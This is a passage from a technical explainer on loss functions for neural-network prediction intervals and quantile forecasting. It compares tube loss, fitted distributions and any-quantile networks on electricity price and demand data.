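- (1 − α) · (l − y) below the interval.

Gradient descent converges where a share α of the outcomes above d lies above the upper bound and a share α of those below d lies below the lower bound, so total coverage is 1 − α. A lower r moves the interval down. If validation coverage is too high, the forecaster can narrow the interval by adding a penalty δ · (u − l).

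The table gives the results of these rules for the exponential outcome and 90% coverage.

| Rule | Interval | Width | Misses below / above | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.051 to 2.996 | 2.94 | 5% / 5% | 3.97 |
| Shortest interval | 0 to 2.303 | 2.30 | 0% / 10% | 4.30 |
| Relaxed quantile regression, no width term | 0.084 to 3.932 | 3.85 | 8% / 2% | 4.31 |
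| Tube loss, r = 0.5 | 0.095 to 4.701 | 4.61 | 9.1% / 0.9% | 4.87 |
| Tube loss, r = 0.1 | 0.025 to 2.583 | 2.56 | 2.4% / 7.6% | 4.08 |

Without tuning, both new losses give wider intervals than plain quantiles do. The central interval has the best interval score because that score is lowest at the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. A forecaster who wants the shortest interval therefore shouldn't judge it by the interval score.

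For r other than 0.5, the Tube loss jumps at the dividing point d. Anand and colleagues mention the jump and report that it caused no problems for gradient descent. But their coverage result is for the interval with the lowest average loss, and the jump changes which interval that is. For an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a 90% target and r = 0.1, gradient descent settles on the interval from 0.01 to 0.91, which has the right coverage, because the jump doesn't affect the gradient. The interval from 0.077 to 0.923 has a lower average loss but covers only 85%. Comparing models by their Tube loss on validation data could therefore favour one with poor coverage.

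In an experiment with strongly right-skewed noise and an 80% coverage target, Anand and colleagues reduced the average interval width by 21.8%, from 6.47 to about 5.06, by moving r from 0.5 to 0.1. The true central interval for this noise is 5.67 wide, so the reduction compared with ordinary quantile bounds is closer to 11%.

They also compared the loss with pinball-trained bounds, for a 60% target and the same noise. Tube loss with r = 0.2 gave a width of 3.17, and the narrowest pinball interval, with orders 0.20 and 0.80, gave 3.62. Tube loss took 42 seconds to train and the pinball method took 146, partly because it fitted each bound separately. However, the other pinball intervals used higher orders, and with right-skewed noise, lower orders give narrower intervals. The true quantiles of order 0.05 and 0.65 are only 2.93 apart. A forecaster using the combined loss can therefore shorten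 the interval by lowering both bound orders by the same amount.

*Tube Loss based Deep Networks For Improving the Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) uses tube loss to train one network to predict both bounds of wind-speed intervals. It evaluates the forecasts mainly by coverage and average width rather than by the interval score.

### Fitting a whole distribution

A network can also output the parameters of a probability distribution. Training then minimises −log f(y), where f(y) is the density that the forecast distribution gives to the actual outcome. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is, apart from a constant,

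log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The median is μ, and the bounds of the 90% interval are μ ± 1.645σ. The forecaster can also compute any other quantile from μ and σ. The quantiles never cross, and the loss has no weight to tune between the point forecast and the interval.

If the assumed shape is right, this approach also uses the data more efficiently, because every observation helps to estimate σ. With n normal observations, the standard error of the 5% quantile is 1.53σ/√n when it is calculated from the estimated mean and standard deviation, compared with 2.11σ/√n for the sample quantile.

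If the assumed distribution has the wrong shape, more data won't correct the forecasts. A normal distribution fitted to the exponential outcome ends up with the right mean and standard deviation, both 1. But its median is also 1 instead of 0.693, which raises the expected absolute error by 6%. Its 90% interval runs from −0.64 to 2.64 and covers 92.9% of outcomes, and all the outcomes it misses are above the interval. The expected interval score is 4.71, compared with 3.97 for the true quantiles.

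Electricity prices have heavy tails, so this choice is important for them. *NBMLSS* (Brusaferri, Ramin and Ballarino, 2024) compared the normal distribution with Johnson's SU distribution, which has two extra parameters for skewness and tail weight. The table shows results for German day-ahead prices from July 2022 to June 2023. The networks used either one fixed scaling for all data or a scaling based on each input window.

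| Distribution and scaling | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean absolute error | Average pinball loss, 99 percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, fixed | 59.9% | 93.7% | 33.02 | 11.97 |
| Johnson's SU, fixed | 47.5% | 87.2% | 25.87 | 9.39 |
| Normal, by window | 54.2% | 89.7% | 24.86 | 9.09 |
| Johnson's SU, by window | 47.9% | 87.1% | 25.35 | 9.22 |

The more flexible distribution reduced the pinball loss by 22% with fixed scaling, but the normal distribution was slightly better when scaling was done by window. Prices had changed abruptly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so a fixed scaling fitted to earlier years suited the test period badly. This mismatch caused much of the error that seemed to come from using a normal distribution. Brusaferri and colleagues found the flexible distribution better in most of their other comparisons. They name Germany and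 Spain in 2023–24 as exceptions, which they attribute to calmer markets.

### Many quantiles at once

A network can avoid assuming a shape and still describe most of the distribution by learning a grid of quantiles. The usual loss is the average of their pinball losses with equal weights. With a fine grid, the loss approaches half the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals

2 · ∫₀¹ ρ_q(y, c_q) dq,

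where c_q is the forecast for the quantile of order q.

Equal weights give the tails very little influence on the CRPS. For a correct normal forecast, the quantile orders below 0.05 and above 0.95 make up 10% of the range but contribute only 2% of the expected CRPS. A model can therefore have an excellent CRPS and poor 90% bounds. The two bounds contribute much more to the combined loss, about 13% of the total at γ = 0.3.

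The any-quantile network of Smyl and colleagues takes the order q as an input instead of using a fixed grid of orders. Training draws a new random order for each series in a batch. If the draws are uniform, the expected loss is half the CRPS. The distribution of the draws replaces γ, so drawing more orders near 0 and 1 gives the tails more weight.

The study compared two any-quantile networks with other methods for forecasting hourly demand two days ahead in 35 European countries in 2018. The normalised CRPS expresses errors relative to each country's average demand.

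| Model | How it produces quantiles | Normalised CRPS | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-quantile version of the smoothing and recurrent network | Order as input | 1.72 | 2.32% |
| Any-quantile N-BEATS | Order as input | 1.84 | 2.47% |
| Exponential smoothing | Normal distribution | 2.64 | 3.48% |
| Temporal fusion transformer | Fixed grid | 2.92 | 3.96% |
| DeepAR | Student's t-distribution | 2.97 | 3.95% |

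The gap is too large to be due to the loss alone. The networks differ in architecture, and plain exponential smoothing beat both the transformer and DeepAR, which came from a general-purpose software package. A fair test would train the same architecture twice, once on a fixed grid of quantile orders and once with random orders. The load models with three outputs forecast only one day ahead, so their errors aren't comparable with these.

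Smyl and colleagues found that giving N-BEATS the quantile order only in its last block was almost as accurate as giving it in every block, with a CRPS of 212.5 against 211.2 before normalisation. They infer that the representation of a time series is mostly the same for every quantile. This supports sharing nearly all layers between the point forecast and the bounds in the three-output design. Without sorting to undo crossings, the CRPS of the smoothing and recurrent network rose by 35%, although its MAPE hardly changed.

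With all the quantiles, the forecaster can also search for the shortest interval after training. Pouplin and colleagues warn that this search can reduce coverage. The narrowest of many estimated quantile pairs is often one whose bounds are too close together by chance.

Several large forecasting models, pretrained on many series and usable on new ones without retraining, output quantiles at a fixed set of levels. Amazon's Chronos-2, from 2025, has 21 levels between 0.01 and 0.99, including 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, so it provides a median and a 90% interval. TiRex and Moirai 2.0, also from 2025, have nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. They provide an 80% interval, but a 90% interval requires extrapolation or a separate adjustment.

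### When three quantiles are enough

A sum of three pinball losses is enough when users need one point forecast and one interval whose coverage is fixed in advance. For example, Grillo, Han and Werpachowska (2023), in *Prediction interval for neural network models using weighted asymmetric loss functions*, forecast the next day's sales of 15 food products and the revenue of 10 shops. They trained one network on the three losses with equal weights, which corresponds to γ = 1. Its coverage matched the target or fell slightly below it. Separate networks of the same size had almost perfect coverage, but their outputs occasionally crossed and training took more computing time. For a task like this, correcting the joint network's coverage is simpler than switching to a loss with more settings.

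Three quantiles are limiting when different users need different orders. For example, the electricity supplier minimizes its expected cost by buying the 0.75 quantile. Interpolating linearly between the median and the 0.95 quantile gives a purchase 914 MWh above the median, but the right amount is 674 MWh above it. For normal errors, the interpolated purchase is the 0.82 quantile, and it raises the expected cost from about €12,700 to €13,100 an hour. A fourth output for order 0.75 solves the problem if the supplier's costs are stable, but an any-quantile network or a fitted distribution is more practical if they change every day.

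Very rare events need another method. Only about nine hours a year fall beyond the 0.999 quantile, and these often belong to one or two episodes. In the tests by Smyl and colleagues, 98% and 99.8% intervals were often too narrow. A distribution with a suitable tail can be used to extrapolate from moderately large errors to larger ones, but the result then depends on the assumed shape.

None of these losses, as described here, gives the distribution of a total. To plan fuel for a whole day, an operator needs to know how the errors in the 24 hours are related, and even a perfect distribution for each hour doesn't show this. If only the daily total matters, the operator can train the three-term loss on daily totals. If the hour-by-hour path also matters, the model has to generate complete scenarios for the day.
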